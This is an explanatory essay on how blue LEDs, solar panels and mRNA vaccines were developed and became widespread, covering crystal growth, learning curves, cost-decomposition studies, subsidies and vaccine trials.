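Isamu Akasaki began working on gallium nitride at the Japanese company Matsushita as other researchers were abandoning it. Matsushita's pilot line made about 10,000 blue LEDs of the insulating-layer type, but too many were faulty and the company never sold them. In 1978 Akasaki saw through a microscope that tiny patches of his flawed crystals were of high quality, which convinced him that the material itself was sound. He moved to Nagoya University in 1981. By then no Japanese agency would pay for work on gallium nitride, so he won grants for other semiconductors and diverted part of the money.

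In 1986 Akasaki and his student Hiroshi Amano solved the crystal problem with a buffer layer. They deposited about 30 nanometers of aluminum nitride on the sapphire at 500°C and then heated it to 1,000°C. The layer turned into small crystals facing mostly the same way, and clear gallium nitride grew on top. Akasaki remembers planning this, but Amano remembers using the low temperature to try something else on a day when the reactor would not heat properly. Researchers had been using buffer layers for other semiconductors since the 1960s.

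The p-type layer came from another accident. In 1987 Amano was measuring zinc-doped samples with an electron beam and noticed that they grew brighter the longer he exposed them. The treatment did not make the zinc-doped material p-type, but it worked when the group used magnesium instead. In 1989 they announced the first blue LED with a true p-n junction, though they didn't know why the beam worked.

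Nakamura worked for Nichia, a chemical company on the island of Shikoku. He bought a reactor for $2 million, found that it could not grow usable gallium nitride, and spent a year and a half altering it in the mornings and testing it in the afternoons. He solved the problem by adding a second stream of gas that pressed the reacting gases down onto the hot sapphire. This produced even films on two-inch wafers, which a factory could use.

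In 1992 his group also explained why the electron beam worked. The reactor uses ammonia to supply nitrogen, and hydrogen from the ammonia attaches to the magnesium and disables it. The beam had heated the crystal and driven the hydrogen out. Baking at more than about 400°C in a gas without hydrogen does the same for many wafers at once. Gertrude Neumark Rothschild, a physicist at Columbia University, had applied for a patent on a similar idea in 1988.

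A plain junction was still too dim. Nakamura's lecture explains why with a formula for the share of electrons that produce light inside the crystal:

efficiency = *Bn*² / (*An* + *Bn*² + *Cn*³)

Here *n* is the density of electrons and holes, and *A*, *B* and *C* are constants. *An* is the loss at defects, *Bn*² is the light emitted, and *Cn*³ is a loss that matters only when *n* is very high. When *n* is small, defects take most of the energy. In a plain junction the electrons spread over about 1,000 nanometers. Nakamura added a layer of indium gallium nitride, 3 to 200 nanometers thick in typical designs, whose narrower band gap traps the electrons. This raises *n*, and the light term grows faster than the defect term.

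| Nakamura's blue and violet LEDs | Light output (milliwatts) | Photons out per 100 electrons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain junction, 1991 | 0.042 | 0.18 |
| First with an indium layer, 1993 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| First commercial version, 1993–94 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Very thin indium layer, 1995 | 5 | 9.1 |

Output rose about 120-fold in four years. Lécuyer and Ueyama argue that Nakamura mostly turned methods from RCA and Nagoya into manufacturing processes, and they note that he also drew on another company's work for the indium layer. This fairly corrects the story of a lone inventor. But the table supports Nakamura's claim that the indium layer mattered at least as much as the earlier steps, since useful applications need well over 1 milliwatt.

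### Why Nichia went on

Most researchers preferred zinc selenide to gallium nitride. Its crystals fit the base they are grown on almost perfectly and had fewer than 1,000 dislocations per square centimeter. Specialists believed an LED needed a count that low to be efficient and long-lasting. At a Japanese physics conference in 1992, about 500 people attended the sessions on zinc selenide and about five attended those on gallium nitride, including Akasaki, Amano and Nakamura.

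The specialists' rule that crystals with many dislocations emit little light held for the semiconductors they knew. But indium gallium nitride shines brightly even with a billion dislocations per square centimetre, and in 2014 Nakamura still could not say for certain why. Zinc selenide devices, meanwhile, deteriorated badly. In AI, a similarly reasonable worry about local minima put people off neural networks, which turned out to work.

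Nichia made phosphors, and its founder, Nobuo Ogawa, wanted to expand into LEDs. He kept funding the work despite poor early results. Nakamura worked on gallium nitride because he wanted a doctorate, which required five published papers, and so few people studied the material that he expected to have no trouble publishing. Nichia's main competitor, the car parts maker Toyoda Gosei, had a government grant of about $6 million that it had to repay only if the product made a profit. Its managers later concluded that they would never have started if they had employed semiconductor specialists, who would have advised against it. Not having that advice helped Toyoda Gosei, but other companies have surely lost money by ignoring good advice.

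### From the blue LED to the household bulb

Nichia sold the first white LED in 1996. The company put a yellow phosphor in the plastic cap over a blue chip. The phosphor converts part of the blue light to yellow, and the mixture looks white. Nearly all white LEDs still work this way.

High cost and low efficiency kept LEDs out of homes. Nichia's first blue LEDs cost $18.75 each when most red ones cost pennies, though the price soon fell to $5 and then $1. LEDs were next used in outdoor displays, traffic lights and mobile phones.

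Engineers measure a lamp's efficiency in lumens per watt, where a lumen is a unit of light adjusted for the eye's sensitivity. An incandescent bulb gives about 16 and a fluorescent tube about 70. White LEDs gave around 35 in the mid-2000s and well over 200 by 2021, according to *2022 Solid-State Lighting R&D Opportunities*, a report for the US Department of Energy (Pattison, Hansen and colleagues, 2022). LEDs therefore overtook incandescent bulbs in efficiency years before they overtook fluorescent tubes.

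Those figures are for the LED alone. A bulb also loses energy to heat, to its power supply and to its cover, so the best LEDs of 2020 would have given about 133 lumens per watt in a household bulb. The typical bulb that Pattison and colleagues describe gave 81. Manufacturers save money by using fewer LEDs and running more current through each, which increases the *Cn*³ loss.

That bulb cost about $4 and used 10 watts to replace a 60-watt incandescent. Used three hours a day, it saved about 55 kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $6 at the electricity price implied by the same report, so it paid for itself within a year. At $40, payback would have taken nearly seven years, and few households would have bought one.

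Public money funded research during both delays. NASA and the Pentagon helped fund the early American work, and Japanese agencies supported Akasaki. The US Department of Energy began funding LED lighting only in 2000, after the white LED was on sale, according to its *Research Highlights*. By 2022 the department had paid for 347 projects, which produced 458 patents. In 2011 Philips won the department's $10 million prize for a replacement for the 60-watt bulb. The patents show that the program was productive, but private companies were also investing heavily, and nobody can say how much later cheap bulbs would have come without the program.

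US efficiency standards for ordinary bulbs, which came into force between 2012 and 2014, had a more visible effect, though LEDs did not benefit most at first. The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE 2016) reported that standard incandescents fell from nearly 75 percent of sales of pear-shaped bulbs in 2011 to 8 percent in late 2015. LEDs made up only 8 percent of installed US lighting in 2015, because many buyers had switched to halogen bulbs and compact fluorescents, which also met the standards.

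The LED share of lighting in homes and businesses then rose from 1 percent in 2010 to about 48 percent in 2020, according to federal figures cited in *LEDs were nearly half of the installed base of lighting products* (Fabris, 2024). The Department of Energy's market model, published in 2019, had projected a 2020 share of 33 percent for homes and 44 percent for businesses. The two sources may count lamps differently, but the projection seems to have been too low even a year ahead.

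Worldwide LED sales passed 10 billion units in 2019 and overtook those of fluorescent lamps. The International Energy Agency's *The next wave of LED lighting* (2026) puts the LED share of the market above 85 percent in China and above 75 percent in India, where the government sharply lowered the price by buying bulbs in bulk. Across much of Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, LEDs make up 50 to 85 percent of sales. About 110 countries now set minimum efficiency standards.

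The lamps in use change more slowly because people tend to replace a bulb only when it fails. About 30 percent of the world's household lamps still need upgrading. Europe and North America are behind China and India because so many European and North American homes already had compact fluorescents or better halogens.

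## Solar power: costs that fell with every panel made

A solar cell is roughly an LED run in reverse. Both contain a p-n junction, but in a solar cell light frees electrons inside the crystal, and the electric field at the junction pushes them in one direction, producing a current. Manufacturers wire dozens of cells together behind glass to make a panel, also called a module. Silicon worked from the start and remains the standard material, so solar power, unlike the blue LED, did not need a new crystal. High prices held it back, and they fell through a long series of savings, none of them decisive.

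### Who bought solar cells while they were expensive

Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and cells went on sale in 1957. The first real market was satellites, which need a lightweight power source that runs for years without fuel. In *Solar Photovoltaics* (2012), the energy policy scholar Gregory Nemet estimates that the US space program and Department of Defense accounted for more than half of world sales in the 1960s and 1970s. Solar cells could compete in space even when their electricity cost more than $200 per kilowatt-hour, at least a thousand times the US wholesale rate.

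On Earth, the early customers also needed power in hard-to-reach places. Coast guards put panels on buoys, and in the 1970s oil companies used them to run warning lights and foghorns on offshore platforms, where the alternative was sending fresh batteries by boat. Telephone companies bought panels for remote relay stations. None of these customers compared the price with that of grid electricity.

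In response to the 1973 oil crisis, President Nixon's Project Independence made alternative energy a national priority, and the United States spent more than a billion dollars on solar cell research between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Nemet cites a list of the twenty most important improvements in solar cells, nearly all of which date from that decade. Political interest then declined as energy prices fell. The Reagan administration cut the federal solar budget heavily in the early 1980s, and California's generous incentives for wind and solar power disappeared.

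The industry kept growing anyway, largely because Japanese electronics companies put small cells in calculators, watches and toys. A calculator needs so little power that the price per watt hardly matters. Unlike the neural networks that read bank checks, solar cells moved from one niche to the next, and each new group of customers was larger and less willing to pay a high price.

In 1994 Japan launched the first large subsidy for rooftop panels, a rebate that shrank on a published schedule and reached zero after ten years. Nemet thinks the schedule mattered more than the amount, because a large factory takes years to pay for itself and its owner needs to know there will be buyers. Germany followed in 2000 with a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for every kilowatt-hour a panel owner sells to the grid. The tariff quadrupled the world market, and German toolmakers began to build machines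 specifically for making solar panels.

Chinese start-ups supplied much of the German demand. *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), Nemet's summary of his book, reports that nearly all the founders had trained in Australia. They began with used equipment and money from investors, including US pension funds, and built larger and larger factories. Chinese state support in 2009 and 2010 included tens of billions of dollars in cheap loans. China introduced its own feed-in tariff in 2011 and had the world's largest market by 2013.

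In slides from 2019, Nemet gives a cost for solar electricity at each stage:

| Stage | Main contribution | Dollars per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| US research program, 1970s | Better cells and manufacturing methods | 7,000 |
| Japanese rooftop program, 1990s | Predictable demand | 800 |
| German feed-in tariff, 2000s | A mass market and specialized machines | 400 |
| Chinese mass production, 2010s | Very large factories | 18 |

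The $18 figure is probably a record low from a large plant in a sunny place, not a typical price. Estimates of the total decline also depend heavily on the starting point. Nemet wrote in 2012 that costs had fallen 100-fold since the 1950s, and in 2019 that panel costs had fallen more than 10,000-fold since 1957. Panels became much cheaper between 2012 and 2019, but not a hundred times cheaper, so he must have started from different prices.

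### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law extends this to unit costs in general:

*C* = *C*₀ (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−*b*)

Here *Q* is cumulative production, the total number of units made so far, and *C* is the cost of a unit at that point. *C*₀ and *Q*₀ are their starting values, and *b* determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). The learning rate is the percentage drop in cost per doubling.

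The learning rate for solar panels has been about 20 percent since the 1970s, so each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 0.8. Solving 2^(−*b*) = 0.8 gives *b* ≈ 0.32. A panel that cost $100 at the start would cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two, and about $11 after ten, when the industry would have made 1,024 times as many panels.

Wright's law does not include time, so how fast costs fall depends on how quickly production doubles. An industry that has made one megawatt of panels needs to make only one more for costs to fall another 20 percent, while one that has made a million megawatts needs to make another million. Solar costs kept falling quickly only because sales kept growing very quickly.

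### Why the pattern does not show what caused it

The correlation between production and price is not enough to establish that making panels made them cheaper, or that a government can lower the price by buying more. Cheaper panels also sell better, so if researchers cut the cost for reasons unrelated to production, sales would rise and the graph would show the same downward line.

The line can appear even if production and cost have no influence on each other. Suppose that production grows by 30 percent a year because of subsidies, and that research in university laboratories cuts the cost by 8 percent a year. Cumulative production then doubles about every 2.6 years, and the cost falls by 20 percent in that time. An analyst would find a learning rate of 20 percent even though production did nothing to lower the cost. More generally, if cumulative production grows exponentially at rate *g*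 and cost falls exponentially at rate *m*, Wright's law fits perfectly with *b* = *m*/*g*.

The two explanations have different consequences for policy. If production drives the cost down, a subsidy that doubles sales makes all later panels cheaper, but if research does, the same subsidy mainly buys expensive panels early. Historical data can separate the two explanations only when growth speeds up or slows down for reasons unrelated to cost, which does not happen often.

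Other influences can outweigh this pattern for a while, as they did from 2005 to 2007. Cumulative capacity rose from about 2 to 10 gigawatts, which at a 20 percent learning rate should have cut prices by about 40 percent, but prices rose. German and other subsidies had increased demand faster than suppliers could purify silicon. Nemet roughly estimates that the cost of materials caused half of the price increase, and he thinks buyers' willingness to pay more probably caused the rest.

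### How much each improvement saved

A better way to find causes is to work out what goes into a panel and how much each change saved, as Nemet did in *Beyond the learning curve* (2006). In his simple engineering model of panel costs, three changes accounted for almost all of the decline since the 1970s: factories became about a hundred times larger, panels became twice as efficient at turning sunlight into electricity, and purified silicon became cheaper. Workers' growing experience on the production line, which many people regard as the mechanism behind Wright's law, contributed rather little.

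Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, developed the approach further. In simplified form, their model is:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per panel × yield)

The yield is the share of output that works. A more efficient panel produces more watts, which lowers the cost per watt of everything in the numerator. Factory costs include labor, electricity and equipment. Kavlak and colleagues assume that these costs per panel scale with plant size to the power −0.27, so a plant ten times as large spends about 46 percent less on them per panel.

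Dividing the credit among improvements is hard because their effects multiply. Suppose a manufacturer halves the silicon in each panel and doubles the panel's efficiency. Either change alone would cut the silicon cost per watt by 50 percent, but together they cut it by 75 percent, not 100. Kavlak and colleagues split each cost reduction in proportion to the logarithms of the changes behind it, so that the parts add up to the actual total. In this example, each change gets half the credit.

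| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 | Share of decline, 1980–2001 | Share of decline, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel efficiency | 8% | 13% | 15.2% | 24% | 12% |
| Cost of other materials | – | – | – | 22% | 14% |
| Silicon price per kilogram | $126 | $36 | $26 | 18% | 3% |
| Silicon used, including waste (mm of thickness) | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 15% | 8% |
| Wafer area (square centimeters) | 90 | 156 | 243 | 11% | 16% |
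| Typical plant (megawatts a year) | 1 | 13 | 1,000 | 8% | 36% |
| Yield | 75% | 86% | 95% | 7% | 7% |
| **Panel cost per watt (2015 dollars)** | **$29.07** | **$4.08** | **$1.08** | | |

A wafer is the thin slice of silicon used to make a cell. The small remainder comes from changes in factory costs that plant size does not explain in the model.

The causes of the cost decline changed over time. Better cells and cheaper materials accounted for most of it before 2001, and larger factories contributed the most afterward. Figures for the whole period mainly reflect the earlier causes, because $25 of the $28 decline came before 2001. But solar power was still far too expensive for the grid at $4 a watt, so the $3 decline after 2001 mattered more for its takeoff than the larger one before.

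Kavlak and colleagues also divide the same savings by type of activity, attributing 59 percent of the cost decline from 1980 to 2012 to public and private research, 22 percent to economies of scale and 7 percent to learning by doing. The percentages depend on how they assign each improvement. For instance, they credit all gains in efficiency, wafer area and silicon use to research, though they acknowledge that factory experience may have helped with the last two.

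The results also depend on the model. Nemet attributed 46 percent of the cost decline up to 2001 to plant size, while Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8 percent to it. Nemet assumed that a larger plant reduces every cost, including materials, and he measured plant size in watts, so more efficient panels made a plant count as larger. The later model avoids both problems and is probably more accurate, but the large gap between the estimates is a good reason not to rely on any single percentage.

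### How much credit subsidies deserve

Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market, such as the Japanese and German subsidies, account for about 60 percent of the decline in cost. They count the savings from economies of scale, learning by doing and half of the research, because they assume that private companies did about half of the research and were motivated by expected sales. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the figure would still be about a third.

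This probably gives policy too much credit. The 60 percent includes everything a growing market could have caused, but subsidies created only part of that market. According to Nemet, demand for solar power in calculators, relay stations and remote homes kept the industry growing from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s without direct government support. The case for crediting subsidies is much stronger after 2000, when they paid for most of the demand for the new factories' output.

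Some savings came from outside the solar industry. Until the mid-2000s, panel makers mostly used silicon wafers that chipmakers had rejected as too impure. The wire saws that slice silicon into wafers came from the makers of radial tires. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that such outside contributions account for at most 23 percent of the decline in cost. Like neural networks, solar power got some of its inputs from industries serving other customers, but it relied on them less than neural networks did and eventually outgrew them. By 2012 solar cells used about 90 percent of the world's purified silicon.

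Martin Green, an Australian solar researcher whose former students include founders of the Chinese industry, objects to the whole method. In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019), he argues that it misses the "butterfly effect" of chance meetings between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. The objection is partly right, because an engineering model can show how much money large factories saved but not why someone built them in China in the 2000s. But costs had already fallen sevenfold by 2001, mostly before those founders entered the business, so the decline did not depend on any one group.

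### Nemet's nine drivers

Nemet turned to interviews because he suspected that the quantitative studies were leaving out important causes, such as the movement of knowledge between countries. He spoke to 75 people in 18 countries and concluded that nine things had made solar power cheap:

| Driver | In the case of solar power |
|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | Physicists had worked out how light interacts with matter before anyone built a useful cell |
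| Evolving research priorities | Work moved from better cells to better manufacturing |
| Knowledge spillovers | Chipmakers and other industries supplied methods and machines |
| Modular scale | The same basic cell works in a calculator and in a power station |
| Niche markets independent of policy | Some customers paid high prices without a subsidy |
| Robust policy support | When one country lost interest, another took over |
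| Iterative upscaling | Companies built each generation of factories larger than the last |
| Learning by doing | Manufacturers and installers improved with practice |
| Delayed system integration | Grids could ignore the problem of night and clouds while solar power was rare |

Modular scale makes the other drivers easier. A company can sell a single solar cell, learn from it and improve the next batch within months, whereas a company that builds conventional nuclear reactors has to find a customer for an entire power station and may wait a decade for the results. Modularity also made niche markets possible, because solar cells could be small enough to power a watch. Nemet calls solar power fortunate in this respect, because many technologies have no customers willing to pay for an early version.

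The list is a plausible account of one success, but it doesn't show which of the nine drivers were necessary. Thin-film solar cells, which use far less material than ordinary silicon cells, had nearly all the same advantages. Calculators used them, they came in any size, and their makers could get the same subsidies. They seemed better suited to mass production, yet ordinary silicon kept most of the market.

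Nemet thinks steadier government support could have shortened the process, which took six decades. By 2019, prices were lower than the most optimistic experts had expected for 2030.

### In what sense solar power is dominant

The world generated 2,778 terawatt-hours of solar electricity in 2025, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the British energy think tank Ember. That was 30 percent more than the year before and more than ten times the 2015 total. Solar power supplied nearly 9 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, based on total demand of 31,779 terawatt-hours, which Argus Media cites from the same survey. Its share reached just over 10 percent in the first half of 2026, up from 5.6 percent three years earlier, according to pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026).

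Solar power was the largest source of growth in the world's electricity supply in 2025, but it does not dominate the total, 33 percent of which still came from coal. The increase in solar generation that year equaled three quarters of the increase in demand and was 18 times the increase in gas generation. The International Energy Agency expects solar power to remain the largest source of new supply in 2026, with output rising by about 600 terawatt-hours, according to Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026).

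Capacity figures make solar power look more dominant than it is. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *Solar surpasses coal in China, becomes top power source* that China's solar capacity passed its coal capacity in 2026 and made up almost a third of the national total at the end of July. But capacity is the most a plant can produce, and panels reach it only in strong sunlight. Solar and wind together supplied just 22 percent of China's electricity in 2025.

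Price comparisons have the same problem. Solar electricity is cheapest around midday, when panels produce the most, and a buyer who needs power in the evening must also pay for storage. In December 2025, Ember estimated the cost of solar electricity stored for use at any time to be $76 per megawatt-hour. Energy Connects' *Cheaper Battery Storage Enabling 'Anytime' Solar, Ember Says* describes this as highly competitive with new fossil fuel plants.

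Lack of storage is becoming the main limit on solar power as it spreads, but that limit is easing quickly. Battery costs fell by 45 percent in 2025, and the batteries installed that year could shift 14 percent of the added solar generation from midday to other hours. Ember expects that share to be 34 percent in 2026. Nemet's 2019 slides place low-cost solar power in 2017 and widespread adoption in 2040, 83 years after the first cells went on sale.

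## mRNA vaccines: separate advances joined in an emergency

Unlike solar cells, which sold in one niche market after another for decades, mRNA vaccines had no customers until December 2020, thirty years after researchers first injected mRNA into a living animal. The molecule breaks down quickly, causes inflammation and cannot get into cells by itself. Different groups solved these problems at different times, often while working on other medicines. The COVID-19 pandemic then brought funding for large trials much sooner than any company would otherwise have run them.

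### How an mRNA vaccine works

A cell stores its genes as DNA in its nucleus. To make a protein, it copies a gene into mRNA, a strand built from four chemical letters (A, C, G and U). The copy leaves the nucleus and travels to the ribosomes, which assemble the protein the letters specify. The cell soon breaks the mRNA down.

Most older vaccines contain a weakened or killed virus, or one of its proteins. An mRNA vaccine instead contains instructions for making a protein. In the COVID-19 vaccines, that protein is the spike, which the virus uses to enter cells. The vaccinated person's cells make the spike and display it on their surface, and the immune system responds with antibodies and with T cells, some of which kill infected cells.

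Manufacturers usually make traditional vaccines by growing viruses in large vats of living cells. They make mRNA with an enzyme and a DNA template instead, and can switch to a new disease by changing the template's sequence. *mRNA vaccines for infectious diseases* (Chaudhary, Weissman and Whitehead, 2021) reports that a five-liter reactor can produce almost a million doses in a single reaction.

### The first experiments

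In 1978 two groups used liposomes, tiny bubbles of fat, to carry mRNA into mouse and human cells. But researchers still had to purify mRNA from living cells. In 1984 Paul Krieg and Douglas Melton used an enzyme from a virus to make large amounts of mRNA in a test tube, and frog eggs injected with it produced the protein it encoded. Krieg later described the path to the vaccines as "a long series of steps" (Dolgin 2021, *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines*, Nature).

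In 1990 the biochemist Philip Felgner and his colleagues injected mRNA, with nothing around it, into the leg muscles of mice. The mRNA carried instructions for easily detected proteins such as luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, and the muscles produced these proteins. Three years later another group injected mice with liposomes containing mRNA for an influenza protein, and the mice developed T cells that could kill infected cells.

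These experiments showed that the idea worked in principle, but results from the first human trial of an mRNA vaccine against an infectious disease, rabies, did not appear until 2017. *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (Karlsson Hedestam and Sandberg, 2023), the scientific background to that year's Nobel Prize in Medicine, explains that most researchers thought DNA vaccines more promising because DNA is more stable. DNA vaccines then did poorly in people, probably because DNA has to reach the nucleus, while mRNA only has to get inside the cell. Researchers then turned to viral vectors, harmless viruses that carry a gene into cells. This was a sensible choice, and viral vectors later produced effective vaccines against Ebola and COVID-19.

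### How chemists made mRNA last longer

Enzymes in the body quickly destroy loose mRNA, often starting from the ends. Natural mRNA has a chemical cap at one end and a long tail of A's at the other, which slow this breakdown and help ribosomes start making protein. Manufacturers copy both features, and tails of more than 100 letters work best. In 2001, the biochemist Katalin Karikó found that luciferase mRNA with longer tails produced more protein in rat brains.

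mRNA remains fragile, so a vaccine also needs a protective coating. But the mRNA only has to last long enough for cells to make some protein, and its rapid breakdown makes the vaccine safer.

### Karikó and Weissman's modified letters

Funding agencies repeatedly rejected Karikó's grant applications, and in 1995 the University of Pennsylvania demoted her. In the late 1990s she began working with Drew Weissman, an immunologist there who wanted to make an HIV vaccine. In remarks quoted by the Progress Educational Trust, Weissman recalled that people at meetings used to tell him "mRNA will never work".

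Karikó and Weissman added mRNA for an HIV protein to dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system to an infection. The cells used it to stimulate T cells, as the researchers had hoped, but the mRNA itself also triggered an immune reaction in the dendritic cells. At first this looked like a benefit, because the reaction makes dendritic cells better at stimulating T cells. The researchers later realized that it also causes inflammation and reduces the amount of protein that cells make.

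In 2004 they and their colleagues tested four artificial strands, each made of one repeated letter. Only the strand of U's activated the dendritic cells. Around the same time, other researchers identified sensors in human cells that react to viral RNA, which explained how a cell could tell one RNA from another.

Karikó and Weissman published their main experiment in 2005. They first compared RNA from different sources and found that mRNA from mammals triggered no inflammatory response, while RNA from bacteria and RNA made in a test tube did. Mammalian RNA contains many letters that the cell has chemically altered, so they made versions of synthetic RNA with different letters altered, added each to dendritic cells and measured the inflammatory signals. Altering the U's stopped the cells' response. Altering only the A's or C's blocked some of the cells' sensors, but the cells still reacted.

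They then showed that mRNA containing pseudouridine, an altered U, also made cells produce more protein. Ordinary synthetic mRNA activates an antiviral enzyme that shuts down protein production, and the altered version activates it less. The change therefore made higher doses tolerable and increased the protein produced from each dose. Chemists had known about pseudouridine since 1951, but they had little reason to put it in a medicine until researchers understood the immune response to synthetic mRNA.

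The 2005 paper attracted little attention at first, but mRNA research was never completely neglected. CureVac, a German company, had been working on mRNA since 2000, and BioNTech and Moderna followed in 2008 and 2010. Karikó joined BioNTech in 2013, and investors paid about $600 million for Moderna shares when the company went public in 2018. Mainstream science may have ignored mRNA in the 1990s, but by 2020 the field was well funded, though it still had no product.

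### How lipid nanoparticles get mRNA into cells

Messenger RNA (mRNA) is large and negatively charged, so the negatively charged membrane around a cell repels it. In the 1980s Felgner made liposomes from positively charged lipids (fatty molecules), which bind the mRNA and fuse with the membrane. The liposomes worked well in laboratory dishes but were toxic in animals.

Pieter Cullis's group at the University of British Columbia helped to solve this with ionizable lipids, whose charge depends on the acidity of their surroundings. A standard formula gives the share of molecules with a positive charge:

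share charged = 1 / (1 + 10^(pH − pKa))

A lower pH means more acid, and the pKa is the pH at which half the molecules are charged. For a lipid with a pKa of 6.4, a typical value for this purpose, the formula gives:

| Stage | pH | Share charged |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing the lipids with mRNA in the factory | 4 | more than 99% |
| In the blood or tissue | 7.4 | 9% |
| Inside the pocket in which a cell takes in the particle | about 5.5 | 89% |

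The charge binds the mRNA during manufacture and nearly disappears while the particle travels through the body. It returns inside the cell, where it helps the particle break out of the pocket and release the mRNA. The lipid nanoparticle also contains cholesterol and two other lipids that keep it stable and control its size.

Companies first developed these particles mainly for a different class of drug. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first drug to use lipid nanoparticles, patisiran, which treats a rare inherited disease with short pieces of RNA that stop the liver from making a harmful protein. Chaudhary and colleagues note that both COVID-19 mRNA vaccines use one of patisiran's supporting lipids, which regulators had already accepted.

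### The stabilized spike

A coronavirus's spike protein is unstable and changes shape as the virus fuses with a cell. Antibodies against the new shape act too late to block infection, and cells making the spike for a vaccine would produce some of it in that shape.

Researchers found they could lock such proteins in the earlier shape by replacing a few of their building blocks with a stiff one, proline. They did this with proteins from HIV and from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections. Barney Graham's team at the US National Institutes of Health then worked with Moderna on a vaccine that used a locked spike to protect against MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. The method does not depend on mRNA, and Johnson & Johnson and Novavax used it in other types of COVID-19 vaccine.

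### What the pandemic changed

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days and began human trials 66 days later. According to Maclean's, BioNTech was already working with Pfizer on an mRNA flu vaccine and redirected its efforts to the coronavirus. Both vaccines were available 11 months after work on them began, compared with four years for the mumps vaccine, the previous record.

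Normally a company tests a vaccine in three phases, stops to study the results of each, and invests in large-scale production only once success looks likely. If a factory costs $500 million and a candidate has a one in five chance of working, a company that builds the factory before the trial ends would waste $400 million on average. Waiting makes sense when a year's delay costs the company little, but in 2020 a delay would have greatly harmed the public.

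The US government committed $1.95 billion to Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine and $2.48 billion to Moderna's. Pfizer's deal was an order for 100 million doses that depended on FDA authorization, so the company still risked its own money on the trials but knew it would have a buyer if they succeeded. Moderna also received money for development. Regulators let the trial phases overlap. Pfizer and BioNTech registered all three phases as a single study, which began on April 29, and Moderna started its phases in March, May and July.

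The spread of the virus also made the trials faster, because a vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have fallen ill for researchers to compare the groups. *From Bench to the Clinic* describes the design of the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, in which 152 sites randomly assigned volunteers to receive two injections of vaccine or placebo, 21 days apart. The counts below, from *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*, include only people who became ill after their second injection.

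| | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | about 43,500 | about 30,000 |
| Cases in the vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| Cases in the placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy | 95% | 94.1% |

When the groups are equal in size, efficacy is roughly 1 minus the ratio of cases in the vaccine group to cases in the placebo group, and 1 − 8/162 is 95 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval was narrow, at 90.3 to 97.6 percent, even though only about 0.75 percent of the Pfizer–BioNTech placebo group became ill. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed ten times as many volunteers or far longer than the few months it took. The MERS and original SARS outbreaks were too small to provide enough cases for such a trial or enough customers for a vaccine.

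### What was ready before 2020

The main components all existed before the emergency. Researchers had been able to make mRNA since 1984 and to reduce the immune reaction it provokes since 2005, and by 2018 they had an approved delivery system and a method of stabilizing the coronavirus spike protein. *The mRNA vaccine revolution is the dividend from decades of basic science* (Casadevall, 2021) credits that earlier research for the vaccines. This is right about the components, but it leaves out that no company had yet shown that an mRNA vaccine protected people from any disease. Finding out required a trial costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

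CureVac's vaccine shows that money and urgency were not enough. The company used lipid nanoparticles and ran its trial in the same pandemic, but it kept unmodified letters instead of applying the 2005 discovery. Its vaccine did much worse than those with modified letters. Its efficacy was only 48.2 percent, according to *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19*. Karlsson Hedestam and Sandberg think the main reason was a lower dose, and that modified letters were critical because they made higher doses possible. The comparison is imperfect because more resistant variants of the virus were spreading by then.

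Moderna's flu vaccine gives some idea of how long the first mRNA vaccine might have taken without the pandemic. Moderna was testing mRNA flu vaccines in people in the 2010s, but the FDA did not approve one until August 2026, even though by then the company had billions of dollars from COVID-19 sales and years of manufacturing experience. The pandemic therefore probably brought the first mRNA vaccine forward by at least several years.

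### Whether mRNA vaccines are dominant

mRNA became the usual type of COVID-19 vaccine in the United States and Europe, but many other countries relied more on killed viruses or viral vectors. Most vaccines against other viruses still use older methods. So mRNA is dominant for one disease in some of the world's richest countries, and much less established than neural networks are in AI or LEDs in lighting.

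The main market for mRNA vaccines has also shrunk. Moderna reported revenue of about $19 billion for 2022 and about $3 billion for 2024, as fewer people sought boosters. BioSpace reported that the company dropped three vaccine candidates in November 2025. An emergency can create a market quickly, but much of the demand goes away when the emergency ends. Solar subsidies lasted longer and helped make panels cheap enough to sell without subsidies.

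Politics has become an obstacle too. In 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., canceled about half a billion dollars of funding for mRNA vaccine projects (IFLScience, *For The First Time Ever, A Personalized mRNA Cancer Vaccine Has Cleared*, 2026). Early in 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine. It later agreed to do so, although its scientists pointed to shortcomings in the data (Alvarado, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine*, 2026).

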